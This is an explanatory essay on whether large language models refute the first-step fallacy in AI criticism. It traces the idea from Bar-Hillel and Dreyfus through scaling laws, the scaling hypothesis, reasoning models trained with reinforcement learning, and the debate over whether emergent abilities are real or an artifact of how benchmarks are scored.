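# Do large language models refute the first-step fallacy?

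## What the first-step fallacy says and what would refute it

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of inferring from limited early success that a project is on the way to its final goal. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the term for more than fifty years, mostly against researchers who presented a program that did one thing passably as the beginning of a machine that would do everything well. The final goal in this case is general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across most kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with this ability is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A chess computer has only narrow intelligence because it can only play chess.

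The mistake usually rests on the continuum claim, that narrow and general intelligence lie on one path, so any progress with narrow systems is also progress towards general ones. If the claim is false, the chess computer may not be progress towards AGI at all.

### From Bar-Hillel to Mitchell

The term comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who took up machine translation in 1951. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel told a society of AI researchers that people in their field take a first step and then regard the rest as "nothing more than an exercise in technical ability". Bar-Hillel thought the opposite, that getting a computer from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much easier than getting it from there to doing it well.

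Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel's criticism was too generous. Bar-Hillel had objected that the remaining distance was greater than it looked, but Dreyfus doubted that the early steps led to the goal at all. He argued that to call something even an easy first step, one must have reason to believe that more steps of the same sort would eventually reach the goal. Without such a reason, the steps might as well be "strides in the opposite direction". One of his examples was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems stated in a restricted form of English. Bobrow's thesis described it as a first step toward natural language communication with computers. Dreyfus noted that five years later, nobody had produced the more sophisticated theory that was supposed to follow.

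The fallacy's best-known image, of climbing a tree to reach the moon, is older than the book. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) criticized two researchers for defining progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree would be making progress toward a flight to the moon. In his 2012 history of such fallacies, the climber is a monkey, and Dreyfus credits the joke to his brother Stuart, an engineer. The image works because each branch does bring the monkey closer to the moon, and anyone measuring its altitude would record steady gains until it reached the top of the tree.

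In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) updated the list of supposed first steps, which now includes the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which some had greeted as a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's 2012 definition of the fallacy as thinking that AI has been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". But her own heading for it, "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence", is the continuum claim itself. That makes the fault a false belief about intelligence rather than a bad inference, and the difference matters when the example is a language model.

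### The gap that early success hid

Both critics thought they knew what was missing despite the successes. Mitchell, following Dreyfus, names common sense, by which she means people's vast knowledge of the world and their ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen and decide what to do. Machine translation, Bar-Hillel's own field, shows how a project can lack this for years without anyone noticing.

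Machine translation began very well. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that by 1952 researchers were getting usable results from little more than a dictionary that listed English counterparts for each Russian word. They worked the procedure by hand, as a machine would have done, and a patient specialist with time could mostly make sense of the output. Researchers then solved thousands of smaller problems, such as how to handle idioms and how to fit the dictionary into a small memory. A publicised demonstration in 1954 made machine translation a matter of national prestige. By the mid-1960s, according to Dreyfus, five American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on it.

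*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses the sentence "The box was in the pen" to illustrate the problem. The sentence describes where a boy called John found his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and readers choose the enclosure without noticing because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. No dictionary contained that fact. Bar-Hillel argued that it wouldn't help to have the machine examine more of the surrounding words, as the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed in 1949, because those words make the meaning clear only to a reader who already knows about boxes and pens.

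Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called the idea "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are endless. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, so an encyclopedia would not be enough without a way to draw the right inference at the right moment.

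He also explained why the experts had misjudged how much work remained. A Russian sentence of twenty words, several of them ambiguous, might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program cuts the ambiguous words down to four, with three meanings each, 81 renderings remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the candidates, but the remaining ambiguities are the ones that grammar and neighbouring words cannot settle and that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel called the belief that the work is then nearly over an instance of the "80% fallacy", because the last fifth of the job takes many times the effort of the rest, and he thought some of it could not be done at all.

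Other parts of the field had the same gap. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described a planned program, the advice taker, that would deduce from 16 premises that a man at his desk who wants to be at the airport should walk to his car and drive. In the discussion printed with the paper, Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the ones that mattered, and said he was not persuaded that "even the first step" had been taken. McCarthy answered that the small example already contained all the conceptual difficulties, so solving them there would make it easy to add complexity later. This gave a reason to expect the small case to grow into the large one, which Bobrow had not done. In practice, the expectation was not met. Mitchell finds the same weakness in the expert systems of the 1980s, which were built from rules that specialists had dictated.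 According to Mitchell, the specialists relied on common sense they were unaware of and never wrote down, and the programs broke when a case departed from the expected.

### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the fallacy against language models may be making any of three claims. The first is a rule of inference, that early success does not show that the last step will succeed. The second is that the continuum claim is false, and the third is that language models are an example of early success that is not progress toward general intelligence. Someone can accept the rule of inference and still believe, on other grounds, that intelligence is a continuum, or reject the continuum claim for chess computers but think that language models were never narrow.

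The rule of inference is about how much a piece of evidence supports a prediction, and a little probability makes it exact. Let G stand for a project's reaching its goal and S for its having early success. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of G after seeing S = odds of G before × P(S if G) ÷ P(S if not G).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project in ten reaches its goal and that all of those start well. If nine in ten of the failures also start well, a good start raises a project's chance of reaching its goal from 10 per cent to 11. If only one failure in ten starts well, a good start raises it to 53 per cent. Early success is therefore some evidence of eventual success, but it is weaker evidence when more of the failures also start well. In AI, dead ends had often started well. Dreyfus found an early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty in each of game playing, problem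 solving and translation.

To defeat the rule in a particular case, one would have to show that dead ends of this kind rarely start so well, or produce a tested theory of why the later steps should resemble the earlier ones. Reaching the goal would do neither. The perceptron, a simple neural network that the US Navy demonstrated in 1958, shows why. Mitchell recounts a *New York Times* report that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Dreyfus called enthusiasm of this kind "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". The perceptron is a forerunner of the networks behind today's language models. If one of its descendants someday does everything on the Navy's list, the prediction will have come true, but the people who made it in 1958 will still have had no good grounds for it, because what they had seen was equally compatible with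 a dead end.

Machine translation is a precedent. Bar-Hillel declared that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant in his sentence. As a forecast about machines, that was far too strong. By 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be comparatively easy for computers. But the systems that succeeded at translation were neural networks trained on data, so their success did not justify the people who had expected to achieve it by improving a 1950s dictionary.

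The continuum claim, by contrast, is a factual claim about intelligence and the methods for producing it, so evidence can directly support or undermine it. In 1965 Dreyfus asked whether AI was like a body approaching the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last but lies on the same scale, or like the man in the tree, and he chose the man in the tree. He thought programs did well at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but that this success would not carry over to riddles, ordinary language or the recognition of distorted patterns. A single method that moved from the tasks he allowed to the tasks he ruled out, with nothing added but more of the same ingredients, would count against him, while he would be supported if a method stalled at the same place however much one added to it. If a quite different machine reached general intelligence,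 that would not show whether the old method had been on the way there.

Chess supports Dreyfus in one respect, since programs now beat grandmasters and general intelligence did not follow. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a workshop at which Mitchell drew a weaker conclusion, that there may be significant differences between the intelligence of a chess computer and that of a person in everyday life, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This claim is easier to believe than Dreyfus's but harder to test, because almost any single result is compatible with a claim about what may be true.

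Dreyfus's case for a discontinuity was directed at programs that store separate facts and search through them by explicit rules. He set neural networks apart, writing that a computer can simulate one but that the result "is in no sense a heuristic program", meaning a program that works by such rules. His rule of inference applies to language models as it does to anything, but his reasons for denying the continuum do not transfer to them without fresh argument.

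### Whether language models are a case in point

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the network receives a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would have given the actual next token a higher probability. The number of arithmetic operations this process takes is called compute. No one enters a fact about the size of toy boxes. If the finished model understands John's sentence correctly, it does so because something in the text shaped its parameters that way.

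Users of GPT-3 could give it a task without retraining it. In few-shot prompting, a user writes a few solved examples, such as three English words with their French equivalents, then adds a fourth English word and lets the model continue. The examples are part of the text the model is continuing, and its parameters don't change. Deep Blue had no comparable ability, so no one could show it three moves of draughts and have it continue the game.

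According to an early reply to Mitchell, few-shot learning is important, so it is misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. The reply included a concession that people underestimate the gap between tasks for which a machine can have almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks for which it has very little. The objection to Mitchell is sound but limited. General intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks, so a system that picks up tasks from three examples has at least improved in the right respect, which can't be said of a better chess program.

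The strength of this evidence depends on whether the tasks were unfamiliar. Lists of English words with their French equivalents are common on the web, so three examples may only indicate which well-practised routine to run. Mitchell had a related worry about benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. Machines had already passed the human score on several benchmarks for reading and language understanding, but many of these tests could be passed through shortcuts, statistical regularities in the items that have little to do with the skill the test is named after. Evidence that language models are a case of the fallacy would therefore be success that disappears when someone removes the shortcut or changes the materials, a check Mitchell later ran. Success that survives such changes, on tasks with no close relative in the training text, would be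 evidence that they are not.

Even then, Dreyfus's condition would still need to be met. GPT-3 might have gained a real ability, in the right respect, and still have been near the limit of what its approach could achieve. The reply to Mitchell gives no reason to think that more steps of the same kind would keep producing progress. Since 2020 many people have offered one, the scaling hypothesis, which is that simple networks become generally intelligent if they are made large enough and trained on enough varied data. If that is right, the continuum claim holds for language models at least, and confidence in further progress rests on a mechanism instead of a promising start.

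The argument for it has three steps:

- **From size to loss.** Larger models, with more data and compute, have lower loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.
- **From loss to abilities.** As loss falls, models become able to do things that they could not do before.
- **From abilities to generality.** Enough abilities of enough kinds amount to general intelligence, or lead to it.

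Each step could fail even if the others held. Prediction might keep improving without producing any new ability that matters, or a model might gain thousands of abilities and still be unable to do a task that resembles none of them.

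## Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Loss depends on how much probability a model gave to the tokens that came next in text it had not trained on. It is the natural logarithm of that probability with its sign reversed, averaged over all the tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, one at 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one at 0.1 contributes 2.30. These values are in nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits, 1.44 times its value in nats.

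No model can bring the loss to zero, because a sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) therefore splits the expected loss into the entropy of language, which is the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face, and an excess that better models can remove. Nobody can tell from the text alone how much of the loss belongs to each part.

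### Three power laws

The evidence that larger models have lower loss is unusually good. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, in amounts from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When the researchers plotted loss against size, data or compute on logarithmic axes, the points fell on straight lines. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

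- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second)

Each law holds as long as the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. The exponents are small, so progress is steady but expensive.

| What grows | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Growth needed to halve the loss |
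|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | loss falls 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | loss falls 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | loss falls 3% | about 1 million times |

The last figure is 2 raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.050, or 2²⁰. It is optimistic, since the entropy of language may make up more than half of the present loss, in which case no amount of compute would halve the loss.

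Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. This supports the scaling hypothesis as much as the exponents do, because it suggests that progress depends more on size than on clever design.

They were less successful in saying how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data. By their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four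 times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. More compute still lowered the loss, but the supply of text mattered much more than it had seemed to in 2020.

Kaplan and colleagues also did not expect the lines to stay straight forever. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, their compute law predicts a lower loss than their data law allows, so at least one of the laws must fail by then, though they thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) saw at most a slight departure from the trend. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) described the loss of very large models as falling more slowly than the law predicts. They think this is because only one of several components of the loss follows a power law. That component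 measures how high the model ranks the correct token among all the candidates, and across their 32 models it made up a smaller share of the loss in larger models. If they are right, a model's predictions can keep getting better even as its loss curve flattens.

Dreyfus had asked for a reason to believe that more steps of the same sort would reach the goal. The scaling laws are part of such a reason. They gave a numerical forecast and GPT-3 met it, which is far more than Bobrow had for STUDENT. But Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws hold, and so no good way to tell where they would stop holding. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. The laws also forecast loss, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would make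 a model better at anything people care about.

### Why predicting text might require reasoning

The best-known argument that it would comes from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020). Gwern follows an imaginary model through its training and asks what it must learn next to keep improving. He measures its progress in bits per character. An untrained model needs 8 bits for each character. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes every five characters or so, it needs about 5. Learning which words exist lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", lowers it to a little below 3. At about 2, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

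From then on the gains are tiny. Learning to call Janelle "she", instead of choosing between "he" and "she" at random, improves a model's predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead improves them by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern estimated that the models of the time were more than 0.4 bits above that. By this stage a model has learned the easy patterns and can improve only on passages that depend on logic, people's motives or knowledge of the world, such as the fact that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Gwern concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

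Gwern argues that memorising is easier for a model only while there is little to memorise. A network can learn a table of sums more easily than it can learn how to add, but the web contains far more sums than any such table could hold. With enough examples, learning to add becomes the most efficient way to predict them all.

Like Gwern, Bar-Hillel thought that the easy patterns would be handled first and that the rest would require knowledge of the world, but he expected machine translation to stall at that point. Gwern inferred that training would push the model to learn the hard part, because it could improve in no other way. Bar-Hillel's programmers had to supply each missing fact, whereas training automatically penalises a language model, if only slightly, for every fact it lacks.

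The argument's weak point is whether so small a penalty is enough. Gwern wrote that the argument had never convinced him and felt "too much like a magic trick". A model with low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but reaching that loss might require more text than exists or a different kind of network, or the model might keep absorbing surface facts indefinitely. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had picked up few-shot learning without being designed to. Even so, he wrote that he did not know what larger models would learn and knew of nobody who did.

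Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the two numbers are in different units. He calculated the first with a base-2 logarithm, so it is in bits, and in nats it would be 2.30. The second appears to be in nats already, since the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues gives 1.76 nats for a model trained with GPT-3's compute. The loss therefore fell by about 25 per cent. The parameter law gives a similar result, since GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which should lower the loss by about 30 per cent. The correction does not weaken his argument much, because it means that a smaller improvement in prediction was enough to produce the abilities that impressed him.

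### What the critics expected

The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, granted nearly everything in this argument, including that loss would keep falling, that it might reach the entropy of language, and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities. But if most of those abilities affect only the last part of the loss, a difference too small to detect without an enormous test set, then the argument is sound and still no affordable model will ever become intelligent.

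The only evidence against this possibility, nost thought, was a shaky impression that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. On most tasks GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt, did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Some of what looked like new intelligence was apparently already latent in much smaller models. In the essay, nost predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills, and that "little will come of it". The essay appeared four months after nost drafted it, and by then nost no longer endorsed every claim in it.

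The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022) objected to an earlier step in the argument. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he wrote that predicting words "is not tantamount to the kind of deep comprehension true AI would require". GPT-3 could continue almost any text fluently, but when he and a colleague described a thirsty person who had poured a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. He added that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, and might not hold forever. He thought the field might already be near "a point of diminishing returns".

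Both sides accepted that scaling has diminishing returns, since any power law with a small exponent has them, as Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out. They disagreed about what the shrinking gains would achieve. Marcus thought they would not produce reliable reasoning, because networks do well near the examples they have seen and badly away from them. To get reliable reasoning, he wanted to add symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules that work on any input, as the rule for adding two numbers works on numbers nobody has added before. He reviewed the essay two years later in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and wrote that the field was still "mostly chasing ladders to the moon". By February 2025, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, he considered it settled that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

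Bergstrom and West (2025) applied the old term to language models in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson in an online course about these systems. They criticize people who admit that language models can't yet do mathematics or write good scientific papers but are sure that the models "will only get better". Their warning about this inference is sound, but they also forecast that language models would improve "somewhat" and soon run into fundamental limits.

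One of those limits was data, because developers were running out of text written by people, and more and more of what they could collect from the web was the output of earlier models. Training on that output risks model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety of the original. Bergstrom and West compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, a hundred times over. In an example they reproduce, a model that drew handwritten digits produced blurred, nearly identical shapes after thirty rounds of training on its own drawings. Rare events were another limit. A self-driving car may run into a lorry lying on its side because its training data included few overturned lorries.

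### The forecasts and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a fair test of these forecasts because it requires abstract reasoning and was the first item on Bergstrom and West's list of things language models could not yet do. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

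Benchmark questions have known answers, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a new result on a famous open problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points. For nearly eighty years mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, and the model proved them wrong. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive".

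The prediction that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics, and so was the expectation of only modest improvement. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) now bases much of his argument on money and reliability. He cites a report that one family of Anthropic models cost 10 billion dollars to develop, and doubts that improvements will come fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. The worry about cost is reasonable, given an exponent of 0.050 for compute. But it is a different objection from the one he made in 2022, since a method can be ruinously expensive and still lead to general intelligence.

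### More scale or a missing ingredient

These results refute the critics of scaling less clearly than they would if developers had changed nothing but the scale of pretraining, because developers also changed the training method. After pretraining, a reasoning model goes through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result, a program that must pass a set of tests or a proof in a formal language. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a checker marks them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, so the model can discover methods that its training text seldom contained.

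The other change is that the finished model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers a question. Each step becomes part of the text it is continuing, so it can keep a partial result, try an approach, detect a contradiction and start again. A developer can use more compute on a hard question without building a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader shift in the field, from learning during training alone to learning while the model is in use.

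Problems with checkable answers also weaken the argument from data exhaustion. In the photocopying analogy, each generation trains on whatever the last one produced, errors included. A checker removes the errors, and its verdicts add information that was not in the original text. Bergstrom and West themselves said that collapse would not be a serious problem if developers could identify machine-made text and discard it. Discarding just the faulty text also works, but only where something can tell good from bad, and no program can mark a history essay the way it marks a proof.

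Supporters of scaling can fairly say that all this is what they had in mind. Gwern's version of the hypothesis was about simple networks and learning methods applied to varied experience, and text prediction was just the experience available. In 2020 he already imagined a pretrained model as the core of a system that would learn by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, including coding. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he named mathematics as a possible next surprise, because models could now write code and reason in an "inner monologue", and because search and more compute would help. Reinforcement learning is itself a general method that consumes compute, and it has to start from a model capable enough to succeed at some attempts, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

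The critics can point out that they had asked for something very like this. In a comment on the 2021 essay, nost described reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces plausible words much as GPT does, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. Reinforcement learning adds such a critic. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus likened language models to the fast, automatic side of human thought and proposed combining them with something slower and more deliberate. When analysts found that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of the puzzles it was solving, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the finding "extraordinarily vindicating".

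Marcus was arguably right about pretraining alone. His remedy fared less well, at least in its 2022 form, which contrasted symbolic systems with networks that learn from examples. The checkers are traditional symbolic programs, but a network learned to produce the reasoning they reward, in the same tokens it uses for everything else. It is hard to judge from outside how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining, and Marcus complains that little is known about how GPT-6 Astra works.

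For the first-step fallacy, the addition of a second method matters more than who deserves the credit. The first method made a lot of progress, and the second, which is equally general, added to it. This is less clear evidence against Dreyfus than a single method that only needed scaling up would have been, but it is still much better than the record of the 1950s translation dictionaries. However, the second method depends on a way to check answers, and mathematics has better ways to do this than almost any other subject. Marcus expects the new models to do best in fields like this and to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. If he is right, anyone judging by mathematics will overestimate progress elsewhere.

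## Emergent abilities and the dispute over sudden jumps

Kaplan and colleagues could forecast a larger model's loss but not its abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until, at some size, their scores rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and wrote that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

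Arithmetic is the standard example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero while their training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, and then their scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The last rise is less abrupt than it sounds, because OpenAI had trained no GPT-3 model between the two largest sizes.

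The other example concerns the problem that Bar-Hillel thought would defeat machine translation. In the Word in Context test, a model is given two sentences that share a word, such as "pen", and must classify whether the word means the same thing in both. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected its design, since GPT-3 processes text in one direction and is trained only to predict the next token. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google then built PaLM, which has the same one-way design as GPT-3. Its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance, though its 62-billion-parameter version had not.

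This is close to the evidence that would count against Dreyfus. A method had stalled on a task that depends on meaning, and experts had a reasonable explanation of why, but scaling the method up further produced progress. But scoring above chance on questions with two possible answers is far from mastery, and PaLM differed from GPT-3 in its training data as well as its size. On 14 other tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat larger models that were still at chance, and Wei and colleagues thought better data might be part of the reason. They also listed dozens of tasks on which every model was still at chance, many of them in abstract reasoning, and warned that some abilities might never emerge.

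### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models had been improving gradually all along and that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly as models grow, as the scaling laws suggest. If a correct answer is L tokens long and the marker gives no credit for a partly correct one, the model scores only when all L tokens are right. The chance of that is about p^L, assuming that errors on different tokens are independent. They are not quite independent, as the three researchers acknowledge, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones. For an answer of five tokens it gives:

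| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. The number of wrong tokens falls by one each time, but the share of perfect answers rises by 14 percentage points and then by 42. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p at 0.25 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to lack the ability.

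Multiple-choice scoring has a similar problem. A model usually gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, if the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models first, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models' answers showed a jump under all-or-nothing marking. When the same answers were rescored by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, the jump disappeared. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the original marking.

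Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many of the claimed cases came from. Over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking. That figure would mean less if most tasks used those metrics anyway, but a further check avoids this problem. The researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice marking, rescored them with the Brier score, and again found no jumps.

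Finally, they deliberately created emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks got gradually better at reproducing pictures, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

These tests show that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model. They don't rule out real jumps, as the paper explicitly says. The researchers couldn't run new tests on PaLM, which was private, so their experiments don't settle whether the jump on Word in Context was real.

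### What a different metric leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this in their 2022 paper, where they warned that exact-match scoring could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even in models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise.

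Jason Wei made this point in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that knowing 37 is closer than −2.591 is not much use. A smoother metric would matter a lot if it predicted when models would start getting the exact answer, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. He also pointed to a task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, on which the loss itself had a large kink. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Li said the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show a jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

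Long chains of reasoning make the objection stronger. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply near one metre. A long argument is like a row of hurdles, because one bad step can ruin it. At 90 per cent reliability per step, a model would complete a hundred-step argument about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent it would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Bar-Hillel was right that the last part of a job can take most of the effort, but this arithmetic shows that it can also bring most of the benefit. A model can therefore become much more useful over a short period even if nothing inside it changes suddenly.

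There is also evidence of thresholds that no choice of metric removes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size, which is direct evidence for the step from loss to abilities. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to improve. (The figure applies only to this training text and way of dividing it into tokens.)

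For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the measurement with a continuous metric, the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and still found the threshold. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they explained this as a move towards random guessing. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.75 when the score counts errors on all four options. Models that had not yet reached the threshold scored worse than 0.75 and moved towards it as they became less confident in wrong answers, without getting any better at finding right ones. The shape of a curve therefore doesn't establish whether an ability improved suddenly or steadily.

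### Abilities that arrive at random

Most plots of emergence contain one model of each size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that, at each size, differed only in their random starting point. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training examples. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, although models with only one layer never learned the task, however wide they were. A researcher training one model of each size could have drawn either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

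Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model during a sudden jump. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at regular points during training, and ten random starting points for each size. In one task, the model sees the digits 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to predict the 9. The probability it gave to the 9 stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied between runs, and some of the smallest models never succeeded. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

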